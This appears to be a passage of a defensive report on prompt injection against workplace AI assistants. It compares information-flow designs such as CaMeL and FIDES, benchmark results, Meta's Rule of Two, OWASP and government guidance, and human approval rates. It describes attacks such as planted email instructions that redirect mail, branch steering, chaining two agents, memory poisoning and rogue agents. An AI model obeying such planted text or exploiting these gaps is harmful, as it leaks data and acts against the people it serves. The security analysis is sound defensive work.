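Others doubt that better models will solve prompt injection. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, argues that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One of his readers objected that the paper he relied on is about jailbreaks and does not prove that general prevention is impossible, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart.

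A company doesn't need to settle that argument. It already tolerates employees who sometimes fall for phishing, and it could tolerate an assistant that sometimes follows planted instructions if the losses were rare and small enough. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem", but the size of that risk depends on how many attacks arrive and how much damage each could do.

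Suppose an office's assistant reads 50 emails a year that contain planted instructions, each as strong as a typical attack on the Gray Swan benchmark. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 79% at GPT-5.6 Sol's July rate of 3.1%, 18% at Opus 5's September rate of 0.4%, and 5% at Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1%. Most real attacks would probably be weaker, because the benchmark's attacks were selected through a contest.

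An attacker can email 100,000 offices for little money, and at a 0.1% success rate the attack would work in about 100 of them. This is the best argument that any remaining rate is too high, because if a developer cuts the rate tenfold, an attacker can send ten times as many emails. But email providers can detect mass mailings more easily, and a thief who wants one particular company's contracts can't make up for failure by emailing other companies.

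Offices that use the same assistant may also fail together, like agents in a chain that share a model. If an average attack success rate of 0.1% means that one malicious email in a thousand fools every copy of the assistant, an attacker can find that email by testing on a private copy before sending any. The assistants at all the offices that receive it would then fail on the same day.

Better models have probably made the risk tolerable for work in which a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. In the paper example, a 5% yearly chance of receiving too many boxes is a nuisance, and the office can send them back. The same chance of losing every contract in the employee's folders is much more serious, even if the model and its benchmark score are identical. An office facing that risk would do better to restrict what the assistant can open than to wait for the rate to fall to 0.01%.

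## Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Even if a model rarely follows planted instructions, no one can guarantee that it will ignore the next one. Some researchers therefore assume that the model will be fooled and design the surrounding software to limit the harm. The two best-known designs of this kind, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, appeared in 2025. Both use information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and uses code to restrict where data with each label can go.

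### CaMeL plans before it reads

Both designs build on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes dividing the assistant between two models. A privileged model handles the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a name for the summary, which it can use to instruct ordinary software to display or send it.

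Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, found a gap in this. An email can still fool the quarantined model into returning a false value, and the privileged model will use that value without looking at it. CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") therefore keeps track of where each value came from. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, it works like this:

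1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. It has seen nothing but the request.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from outside text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value of a stated kind, such as an email address.
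4. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and carries the tags over to anything derived from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

Planted text cannot add steps to the program or change their order. It can only change the values that the steps handle, and the tags are meant to catch those changes. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag, one for a value's sources and one for the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but each is a record attached to a value, whereas Hardy's capability was a key to a file.

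### FIDES labels everything the agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the agent plan one step at a time. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, which marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

When the agent mixes data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Anything made partly from untrusted text is untrusted, and only people who could read all the ingredients may read the result. Suppose an employee and an outside supplier can read an email, while the employee and two colleagues, Ben and Chloe, can read some meeting notes. If ⊔ stands for mixing, a summary of both gets this label:

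(U, {employee, supplier}) ⊔ (T, {employee, Ben, Chloe}) = (U, {employee})

The software would not send that summary to the supplier, Ben or Chloe on its own authority.

If the planning model reads the email itself, everything it writes afterwards is partly made from untrusted text, so this rule would require the software to block most of its actions. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only the variables' names. The model can pass a variable to a tool, or have an isolated model without tools extract something from it. It can also read a variable's contents, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted and the agent loses its more dangerous tools for the rest of the task. CaMeL doesn't offer this last option because its plan can't change after it has started reading.

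Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and all the details supplied to the tool are trusted. The other allows the agent to send data only to people who already have permission to read it.

### "Send the meeting notes to the address in this email"

Suppose the employee gives this instruction after a meeting with Ben and Chloe. The email comes from outside the company. Besides the visible address, it contains a hidden passage meant to make the assistant attach the supplier contracts and send everything to a different address.

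In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a four-step program before any model reads the email: fetch the email, extract one address from it, fetch the notes, and send the notes to that address. The hidden passage cannot cause the contracts to be attached, because the program has no step that fetches them and the quarantined model has no tools. But the quarantined model may well return the attacker's address, since it is also a valid email address. The interpreter has recorded that this address came from the email, so the check before sending identifies the recipient as untrusted. The interpreter then sends the notes if the policy lists the address as known, and otherwise asks the employee to approve the message.

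FIDES reaches the same point with these labels:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text of the email | Untrusted | Employee, sender |
| Address extracted from the email | Untrusted | Employee, sender |
| Meeting notes | Trusted | Employee, Ben, Chloe |

The planning model decides to send the notes without having read the email, so the decision is trusted, but the recipient's address is not. A policy that requires a trusted address blocks the message. A policy that checks only whether the recipient may read the notes allows the message if the address is Ben's and blocks it if the address is a stranger's.

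The outcome depends heavily on which policy the company chose. In their benchmark tests, Costa and colleagues used policies that did not check the details supplied to a tool. Under such a policy, the trusted decision to call the tool would apparently be enough to allow the call, and the notes would go to the attacker.

Even under the strict policies, the employee must judge whether the address is right. They asked the assistant to look it up, presumably because they didn't know it, so they expect to see an unfamiliar address in the approval box. The attacker doesn't need hidden text either, because the email can give a false address in plain view and both designs will extract it correctly. The software can show that an outsider supplied the address, but it can't determine whether the address is right. The employee would have to check it against a contact list or phone someone.

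The designs limit the loss to one set of notes sent to one wrong address. An ordinary assistant that obeyed the same email could have sent anything the employee could open.

FIDES can narrow the choice further by restricting what the isolated model may return. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight people carries three, but free text has no such limit. If the isolated model had to pick a meeting attendee, the worst outcome would be sending the notes to the wrong attendee, who may read them anyway. This restriction doesn't help when the right recipient is someone new.

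### Six patterns and what each one forbids

A company may not need a design as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What outside text can still do |
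| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model may not see the results of the actions it picks | Nothing, as the model never reads it |
| Plan then execute | Outside text may not change the list of actions | Change their content, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | One document may not affect how the agent treats another | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools may not read outside text | Distort what the other model extracts or drafts |
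| Code then execute | Outside text may not change the program the model wrote | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The user's wording may not influence the final answer | Influence the answer, if it is in the retrieved data |

CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute. The simpler patterns suit narrower jobs. For instance, a map-reduce agent can collect a month's invoices by giving each file to a separate model that may answer only yes or no, then forwarding the files marked yes. An attacker can at most get a malicious file accepted as an invoice, which they could also do by sending a fake invoice.

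Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that these agents give up the ability to do arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents that depend on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider an assistant for email and calendars. They judge that planning in advance would barely reduce its usefulness, since outside text should rarely determine which actions it takes. That seems right for two of their three sample requests, such as telling regular collaborators about a holiday. The third is to reply to an email with whatever information its sender wants. A fixed plan can include a search and a reply, but the sender still influences what the assistant searches for, and they acknowledge that a planted passage could widen the search to sensitive material.

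### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti also helped to create. The original version, *AgentDojo* (2024), has 629 attack cases and 97 realistic tasks, which take place in simulated versions of an office workspace with mail and files, a bank, a travel service and the chat program Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary code inspects the simulated system afterwards, for example to check whether money moved, so no language model has to judge whether an attack succeeded.

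Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on GPT-4o with and without its policies. They compared it with an ordinary agent, to which they also applied the labels and policies. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack, and the number of successful injections in a separate test with attacks.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
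| Ordinary | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of its tasks without policies and 42% with them. FIDES with policies completed 50%, so hiding untrusted text recovered 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the policies. Hiding text is not enough on its own, because the planning model may open a variable and read the attack. Without policies, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES.

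The zeros exclude three attacks on FIDES with policies that AgentDojo's own scoring recorded as successes, which Costa and colleagues discounted after inspecting each one. Across all the agents, they discounted cases in which the software had blocked the action, cases that the policies allowed, and attacks that only changed some text. This is a fair way to test whether FIDES enforces its policies, but a company would still care about some of the changed text.

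Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark" (quoted by Willison). *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives its completion rate as 67%. Nikolaou and colleagues later ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It completed 49 of them (51%), according to their table. The policies stopped at least 17 harmless tasks, and in another 22 the program didn't do what the user had asked.

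Of those two kinds of failure, a better model reduces only planning mistakes, because no model can complete a task that the policies forbid. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a model that reasons at more length, the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed with policies on rose from 41% to 68%. All these figures come from models that are now more than a year old, so today's best models would probably make fewer planning mistakes but run into the same prohibitions.

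### Lost tasks or fewer approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparing 84% with 50% is unfair, because the higher figure comes from letting the unprotected agent take any action. Real agents usually have to ask a person before they do anything consequential. An agent with labels has to ask only when an action breaks a policy.

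Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent finished without asking anyone for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3%, the ordinary agent with labels 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. Prudentia, their improvement on FIDES, finished 59.1%. It tells the planning model what the labels and policies are, so the model can look for a way to finish the task without breaking a policy. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals over the whole benchmark, compared with about 37 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

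This argument is good for a company that would otherwise make employees approve every email and payment. It is weaker for a company that already lets its assistant act alone and accepts occasional failures, because that company would actually lose the tasks.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs for the assistant, approving them one by one takes ten interruptions, while endorsing the email takes one, after which the software treats its text as trusted. But endorsing an email covers much more than approving a payment the employee can see, because the employee vouches for everything in the email, including text they may be unable to see. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screens to future work, and their security results assume that the person would stop every attack.

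These designs also make assistants slower and more expensive to run. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that current methods of tracking information flow add substantial delay. Tallam and Miller estimate that having a second model read ten emails could take more than ten seconds. That delay hardly matters for a report due the next day, but it would annoy an employee waiting for an answer. The second model can be small and cheap, because extracting an address is easier than planning.

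### Steps that depend on what the assistant reads

The hardest tasks for these designs are those in which the agent must take its instructions from outside text. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by this feature. By their percentages, about 20 of the 97 tasks require the agent to read something before it can know its next step, including 2 of the 40 workspace tasks and 7 of the 16 banking tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES mostly blocks these, as its policies require.

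Some of these tasks need very little from the text. If the employee says "check my mail for a meeting request and add it to the calendar", the planning model needs only a yes or no before it can continue. An isolated model can give that answer, then extract the date and time into a variable. Planted text could add a false meeting to the calendar, but could do nothing else. FIDES supports limited answers like this, though Costa and colleagues left them out of the version they tested because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

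By contrast, when Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on another benchmark, WASP, it stopped every attack without a single approval. Attacks on an ordinary agent succeeded between 15% and 61% of the time, depending on the model and the website. But the tasks only involved posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agents never needed to read the text that contained the attack. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, as including plans that change along the way and helpful instructions from third parties, which makes it closer to the supplier mail in the paper example.

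Agents that operate a computer through its screen have this problem at nearly every step, because what they should click depends on what appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the privileged model write out in advance what to do in each situation it can foresee. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models reach without the restriction. Many would have expected less from a planner that never sees the screen, but few companies would accept this drop in performance for ordinary work.

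### Harm without a forbidden action

An attacker who cannot add a step can still supply false or misleading content. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes a summary come out empty. In the paper example, a supplier could state a false stock level, and the assistant would pass it on to the employee without breaking any rule. The labels would mark the claim as coming from outside, but this helps only if the employee's screen displays them.

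When a program has branches, an attacker can use a misleading page to make the reading model report something untrue, so that the program takes a branch the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested it in 74 attack set-ups in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. It succeeded in 90.5% of them against an ordinary agent and in 87.8% against the adapted CaMeL, so planning in advance gave almost no protection against this kind of attack.

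Foerster and colleagues left CaMeL's policies out of their adapted version, since a rule about "click" means little until one knows what is under the pointer. COBRA, Zingrillo and colleagues' design, restores limits by fixing in advance which details and destinations each branch may use. On a benchmark its designers also built, no attack on COBRA succeeded, and it kept 97% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. An independent test would be welcome, but the approach makes sense because a branch that may order at most ten boxes from the existing supplier cannot do much damage, even if a false report leads the program into it.

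The designs also don't protect against malicious text in the user's request. Both treat that request as fully trusted, so they would have treated the outsider's text in SearchLeak and the recommendation links as genuine. Tallam and Miller suggest screening the request before planning, but the screen would be another detector that can miss attacks.

The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested also checks policies only before tool calls and treats the answer to the user as harmless. To stop the image request in EchoLeak, it would have to check the answer too. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests treating links to unapproved websites as a public channel. The list of approved sites would need care, because EchoLeak used a site that Microsoft had approved.

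An observer may learn something from the agent's actions without seeing any labelled data. If a program contacts a supplier's website once for every unpaid invoice, the supplier can count the invoices. FIDES guarantees only that secret data doesn't flow directly to people who aren't allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because one that also prevented such inferences would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something private.

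The influence of outside data is also hard to track when it passes through rewording, decisions or saved memory. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) built a tracker for this called NeuroTaint. Across 400 scenarios, it detected the spread of outside data much better than a baseline modelled on FIDES. NeuroTaint works offline, so it can help investigators find out what happened but cannot block an action in progress.

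### Who writes the policies

Every guarantee here depends on someone writing the right policy for each tool. Many policies are easy to write. For AgentDojo's bank, a CaMeL policy requiring new passwords to come from the user takes a few lines of code. Others depend on facts that change, such as who can open a shared file when the agent sends it. Tallam and Miller point out that a large organisation may have hundreds of tools, and that rules written separately for each will start to contradict one another. Their company sells AI security, but Debenedetti and colleagues also list the burden of writing policies among CaMeL's limitations. Willison is enthusiastic about the design but says he is "deeply nervous" about anything that makes ordinary users think about security policies.

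CaMeL's policies also apply to only one tool call at a time. A company may want a rule about the whole job, for example that the assistant closes or escalates every security ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks such rules against the program before any of it runs. They wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent, each breaking a different rule, and CaMeLoT caught all seven while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They chose the rules to be outside what CaMeL can enforce, so the result is weak evidence of how often this limitation matters. Checking early is still useful because the planning model can fix a bad program before the agent carries out any of it. CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies as rules to check in advance, and most of the other six needed facts available only while the program is running.

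### From research to products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES had become an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. A programmer labels the data that each tool returns and states what each tool will accept, and the software enforces those rules. A trial mode records the labels without blocking anything, so a company can find badly written policies before they interrupt work.

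According to the announcement, output from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation gives a safer default, untrusted and public, and describes it as failing closed, but only the untrusted part does. If a programmer forgets to label a tool that reads payroll files, the software will treat the salaries as public, and a policy against publishing private data won't stop them from being published.

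Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on labels that pass from one program to another. GitHub's MCP server, the connector in Invariant's 2025 demonstration, can now label what it returns from public repositories as public and untrusted, and what it returns from private ones as private and trusted. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding assistant, has an experimental setting that enforces policies based on these labels. With it on, an agent that has read both a stranger's issue and a private file cannot post anything publicly, which would have blocked the leak in Invariant's demonstration. However, because the labels are based on the repository, a stranger's text that an employee copies into a private repository is labeled as trusted.

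These features are for people who build agents or write software. Neither announcement extends them to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that EchoLeak and ReLeak attacked.

Labels can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. Microsoft describes an employee, Alex, who asks an agent to reply to all unanswered email. One email, from Priya, contains sales figures, and another, from Marco, asks about them. The agent has read both, so its reply gets the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, and the software won't send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the reply would go out automatically.

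When one agent passes text to another, it has to pass the labels too. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, a label could have shown the messaging agent that part of its assignment came from the applicant database and not from its user. Microsoft's prototypes put the labels in a field of the MCP message that older software can ignore. An office can therefore introduce labels one tool at a time, but the protection ends at the first program that doesn't read the field.

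Passing labels between companies is harder, because both designs assume that the tools report accurate labels. Microsoft plans to propose a common format to the developers of MCP, which would let a supplier's server and a customer's assistant read each other's labels. But the supplier's server could still mark its own price list as trusted. The customer's software would have to treat the list as untrusted anyway, as it would if the list had arrived by email.

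## Rules for limiting what an assistant may do

A company that buys its assistant usually can't rebuild it around CaMeL or FIDES, but it can decide what the assistant may read, open and send. In late 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Meta and OWASP each published advice relevant to this decision.

### Assume that the assistant will be fooled

David C, who doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed, wrote for the NCSC in December 2025 that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also advised designers to assume that an outsider who fools an assistant can directly use every tool it can call. In the paper example, the supplier could then use the employee's mailbox and place orders.

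David C trusts limits enforced by ordinary code more than attempts to keep malicious text out, and recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the agents in the ServiceNow test would have had only the rights of the user who wrote the ticket, so they couldn't have opened the closed ticket.

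Under this rule, an assistant reading a supplier's email could open that supplier's contract but not a competitor's. The software would need a reliable way to tell who sent the email. If the assistant read mail from five suppliers at once, it could open only what all five may see, which is probably nothing useful.

The NCSC article warns about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and about filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than ten years after they were first described, because developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

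### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that a company can apply to an agent in a few minutes. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

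Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record or an order. A new session starts without any of the earlier text in the model's input. An agent that needs all three properties in one session requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta based the rule partly on Willison's three conditions for data theft. His third condition covers only communication, while Meta's condition C also covers actions such as deleting a file.

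Suppose an office's assistant reads supplier email, sees contracts and sends replies. It has all three properties, so the office has to remove one or supervise the assistant.

| Property removed | New setup | Work the office loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The assistant reads mail only from colleagues | Reading price lists and answering suppliers |
| B | It handles one supplier's mail at a time and can't open contracts | Checking a quoted price against the contract or other offers |
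| C | It drafts replies, and an employee sends them | Replies at night or when staff are busy |

Each option needs more care than the table suggests. To remove A, Meta would let its example email assistant read messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. Even a supplier of ten years is a poor candidate, because it would benefit from knowing its competitors' prices and someone may have broken into its mailbox.

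Removing B, access to sensitive systems or private data, means blocking the assistant from other suppliers' offers in the purchasing mailbox as well as from the contracts folder. An injection could still make the assistant accept a higher price in a reply, so Meta's claim that it would then have "no meaningful impact" is too strong for this office.

Meta would also consider C removed if the assistant could write without approval only to trusted recipients. But if the paper supplier is a trusted recipient, planted text could make the assistant send that supplier a competitor's prices. The office would also have to stop the assistant from saving notes, changing supplier records or loading outside images, which is how data could leak in EchoLeak.

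Removing C probably suits this office best, because the employee's assistant can still compare offers with contracts. It would work much less well for a company that answers thousands of customers a day.

An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because text from the web is still in the model's input. The rule's definition of C also includes changing records, so the agent would have to lose that ability too.

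An agent can comply with the rule and still cause harm. For example, an agent might read supplier mail (A) and order paper (C) without access to private data. It complies unless the office counts the ordering system as sensitive, but it can still order too much paper. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover less serious results of injection, such as misinformation, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

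### Two compliant agents with all three properties

Meta's rule, like Willison's list, covers a single agent, so it leaves a gap when agents work together. Suppose the office divides the work between two agents. The mail agent reads supplier email and puts requests in an internal queue, so it has A and C. The contract agent takes requests from the queue, opens contracts and sends replies. The office treats the queue as trusted because only staff and company agents can write to it, so the contract agent has B and C.

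Both agents pass, but together they have

{A, C} ∪ {B, C} = {A, B, C}.

A supplier can plant text in an email that the mail agent passes on in a request, causing the contract agent to send out a competitor's prices. The same can happen with one agent across two sessions. If the agent reads the email in the morning and saves notes that include the planted text, a new session in the afternoon can load those notes alongside the contracts.

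The office can close the gap by treating a message as untrusted whenever its sender has read untrusted text. The contract agent then has all three properties and needs supervision. But if most agents read some outside text, nearly every message would count as untrusted, and staff would have to approve many actions.

A narrower hand-off would need fewer approvals. The mail agent could choose a supplier and a type of request from fixed lists, with no free text, and the software could take the reply address from the company's own records. An attacker could then use planted text to trigger the wrong standard request, but not to dictate what the contract agent writes or where it sends the reply.

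### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP's list of December 2025, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduced, is a catalogue of risks. It has ten entries:

| Entry | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Agent goal hijack | Outside text changes what the agent tries to do |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with rights it should not have inherited |
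| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or agent brings in harmful instructions |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code |
| Memory and context poisoning | False stored information affects later work |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays agents' messages |
| Cascading failures | One error sets off harmful actions by other agents |
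| Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve harm |
| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own |

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates several security risks. In its example of identity abuse, a coding assistant hands a task to a second agent and accidentally passes on its powerful GitHub key. An attacker then asks the second agent, which should have few rights, to make a private repository public. In its example of insecure communication, an attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description, and other agents send it their instructions.

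A cascading failure can start without an attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, other agents accept the alert, and together they shut down parts of the company's network.

The list's entries overlap, and one planted email could involve half of them. So the list is more useful for finding risks a company has overlooked than for deciding whether an assistant should have access to contracts.

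In August 2026, the page for OWASP (2025) still carried the December version, and Meta doesn't seem to have revised its rule either. OWASP did revise its separate list for language-model applications, which moved excessive agency up to third place. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and incident records agree most clearly. OWASP also took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce limits on agents while they run.

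The newer government advice is stricter than the Rule of Two. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance in which it, the NCSC and four other agencies recommended using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that opens supplier contracts would apparently not qualify, even if an employee approved every reply. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that companies should start with lower-risk uses before widening an agent's privileges and autonomy.

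### How often people catch a dangerous request

The Rule of Two permits an assistant to have all three properties with human approval, so its protection then depends heavily on how well people check. The best figures on this come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This rate doesn't show how many requests they read, because most are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too.

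Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

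Testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than employees would be. But the commands were clearly dangerous, while an attacker would try to make a request look normal. A short email is also easier to read than a command, so the 13.6% may not apply in an office. The drop over a session probably does, because it fits the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had described earlier.

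If approvers in an office caught only 13.6% of self-copying messages, approval would hardly slow a worm. In the earlier example, where infection settled at 75% of agents, β would fall from 0.8 to 0.69 and the long-run share of infected agents would fall to about 71%.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point told the agent to stop asking about commands or bypassed permissions altogether, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

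Anthropic published these figures to support auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). People caught six that it missed, so using both would have raised the rate to only 89.6%. In a separate test by Apollo Research, a safety company, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks after Anthropic had improved it.

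The evidence that auto mode stops prompt injection is weaker. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But without auto mode, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The models resisted almost every attempt without the classifier, so these results are little evidence that it helps.

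### What an approval screen should show

An approver needs to see the action itself, not the assistant's description of it. For a reply to a supplier, this means the full address, the complete text and every attachment. For a change of bank details, it means the old and new account numbers side by side. Ordinary software should copy these details directly from the action it is about to carry out.

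The approval screen should also show where important details came from. Sotiropoulos describes an assistant that declares a supplier payment safe because it has "verified" the policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry has influenced that check, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. Showing the employee that the account number came from an outside email and differs from the one in the contract would be much more useful than the assistant's assurance.

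A genuine change of banks would also arrive by outside email, so the approver still needs time to phone the supplier.

Asking for approval less often should also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about preferences rather than safety, but people evidently pay more attention to a plan. An office could let its assistant send a fixed acknowledgement by itself and require approval only when a reply quotes a contract, changes an order or goes to a new address.

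The May guidance also says that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, planted text could lead the agent to treat an action as too routine to need approval. A setting like Now Assist's supervised mode meets this condition if the software enforces it.

### Identities, permissions, logs and undo

The same guidance describes a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent took these actions.

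**Separate identities.** The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity with its own cryptographic keys, and refusing any agent that isn't in a trusted register. The mail agent could then have fewer rights than the contract agent, and records would show which of them acted. If the agents shared an employee's login instead, their actions would look like the employee's.

As with signed messages, this doesn't stop a mail agent that has been fooled, because it still has valid keys. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take. The company also has to check who the agent is acting for.

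**Short-lived permissions.** The agencies advise replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when a job ends, and checking permissions at each action instead of once at startup. If the contract agent works for 20 minutes a day, a key that expires afterwards is usable for 1/72 of the day. Expiry helps greatly against stolen keys but much less against prompt injection, because the planted text takes effect while the agent is working with a valid key.

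**Logs of hand-offs.** A useful log would record each hand-off's sender, receiver and exact assignment, the person who started the job, and the outside documents the sender had read. The agencies want all exchanges between agents recorded in one log that the agents can't alter. David C also recommends watching for failed tool calls, since attackers probably need several tries. But an attacker who practises on a private copy of the assistant may leave no failed calls to find.

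Full logs are large, and they contain the private data the company is trying to protect, so the company has to restrict access to them too.

**Undoing actions.** The agencies recommend software that can restore an agent to an earlier, known-good version, and they want people to be able to reverse its actions after a task. Restoring the mail agent removes a planted note from its memory, but doesn't cancel the order that the note caused or delete copies that other agents received. The log of hand-offs shows where to look for those copies.

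Requiring approval is most valuable for the actions that are hardest to reverse. An email, for example, can't be undone once it has reached a supplier. A company can require approval before sending, or it can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes to give staff time to cancel them.

### Vendor or customer

The guidance names an audience for each group of measures. Identity design is mainly for developers. Logging and rollback features are for developers and vendors. Monitoring, permission limits and approval during use are for vendors and operators together, which leaves room for each to assume that the other is doing the work. A workable division would give vendors the parts that only they can build:

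| Measure | Vendor | Customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate identities | Gives each agent its own identity and checks it at hand-offs | Sets each agent's role and removes unused agents |
| Short-lived permissions | Makes keys expire when the job ends | Chooses what each job may open |
| Logs of hand-offs | Records them by default, out of the agents' reach | Keeps, protects and reviews them |
| Undo | Saves earlier versions and provides a way to restore them | Tests the restoration and holds irreversible actions |
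| Human approval | Shows the exact action and its sources | Chooses which actions need it and gives approvers time |

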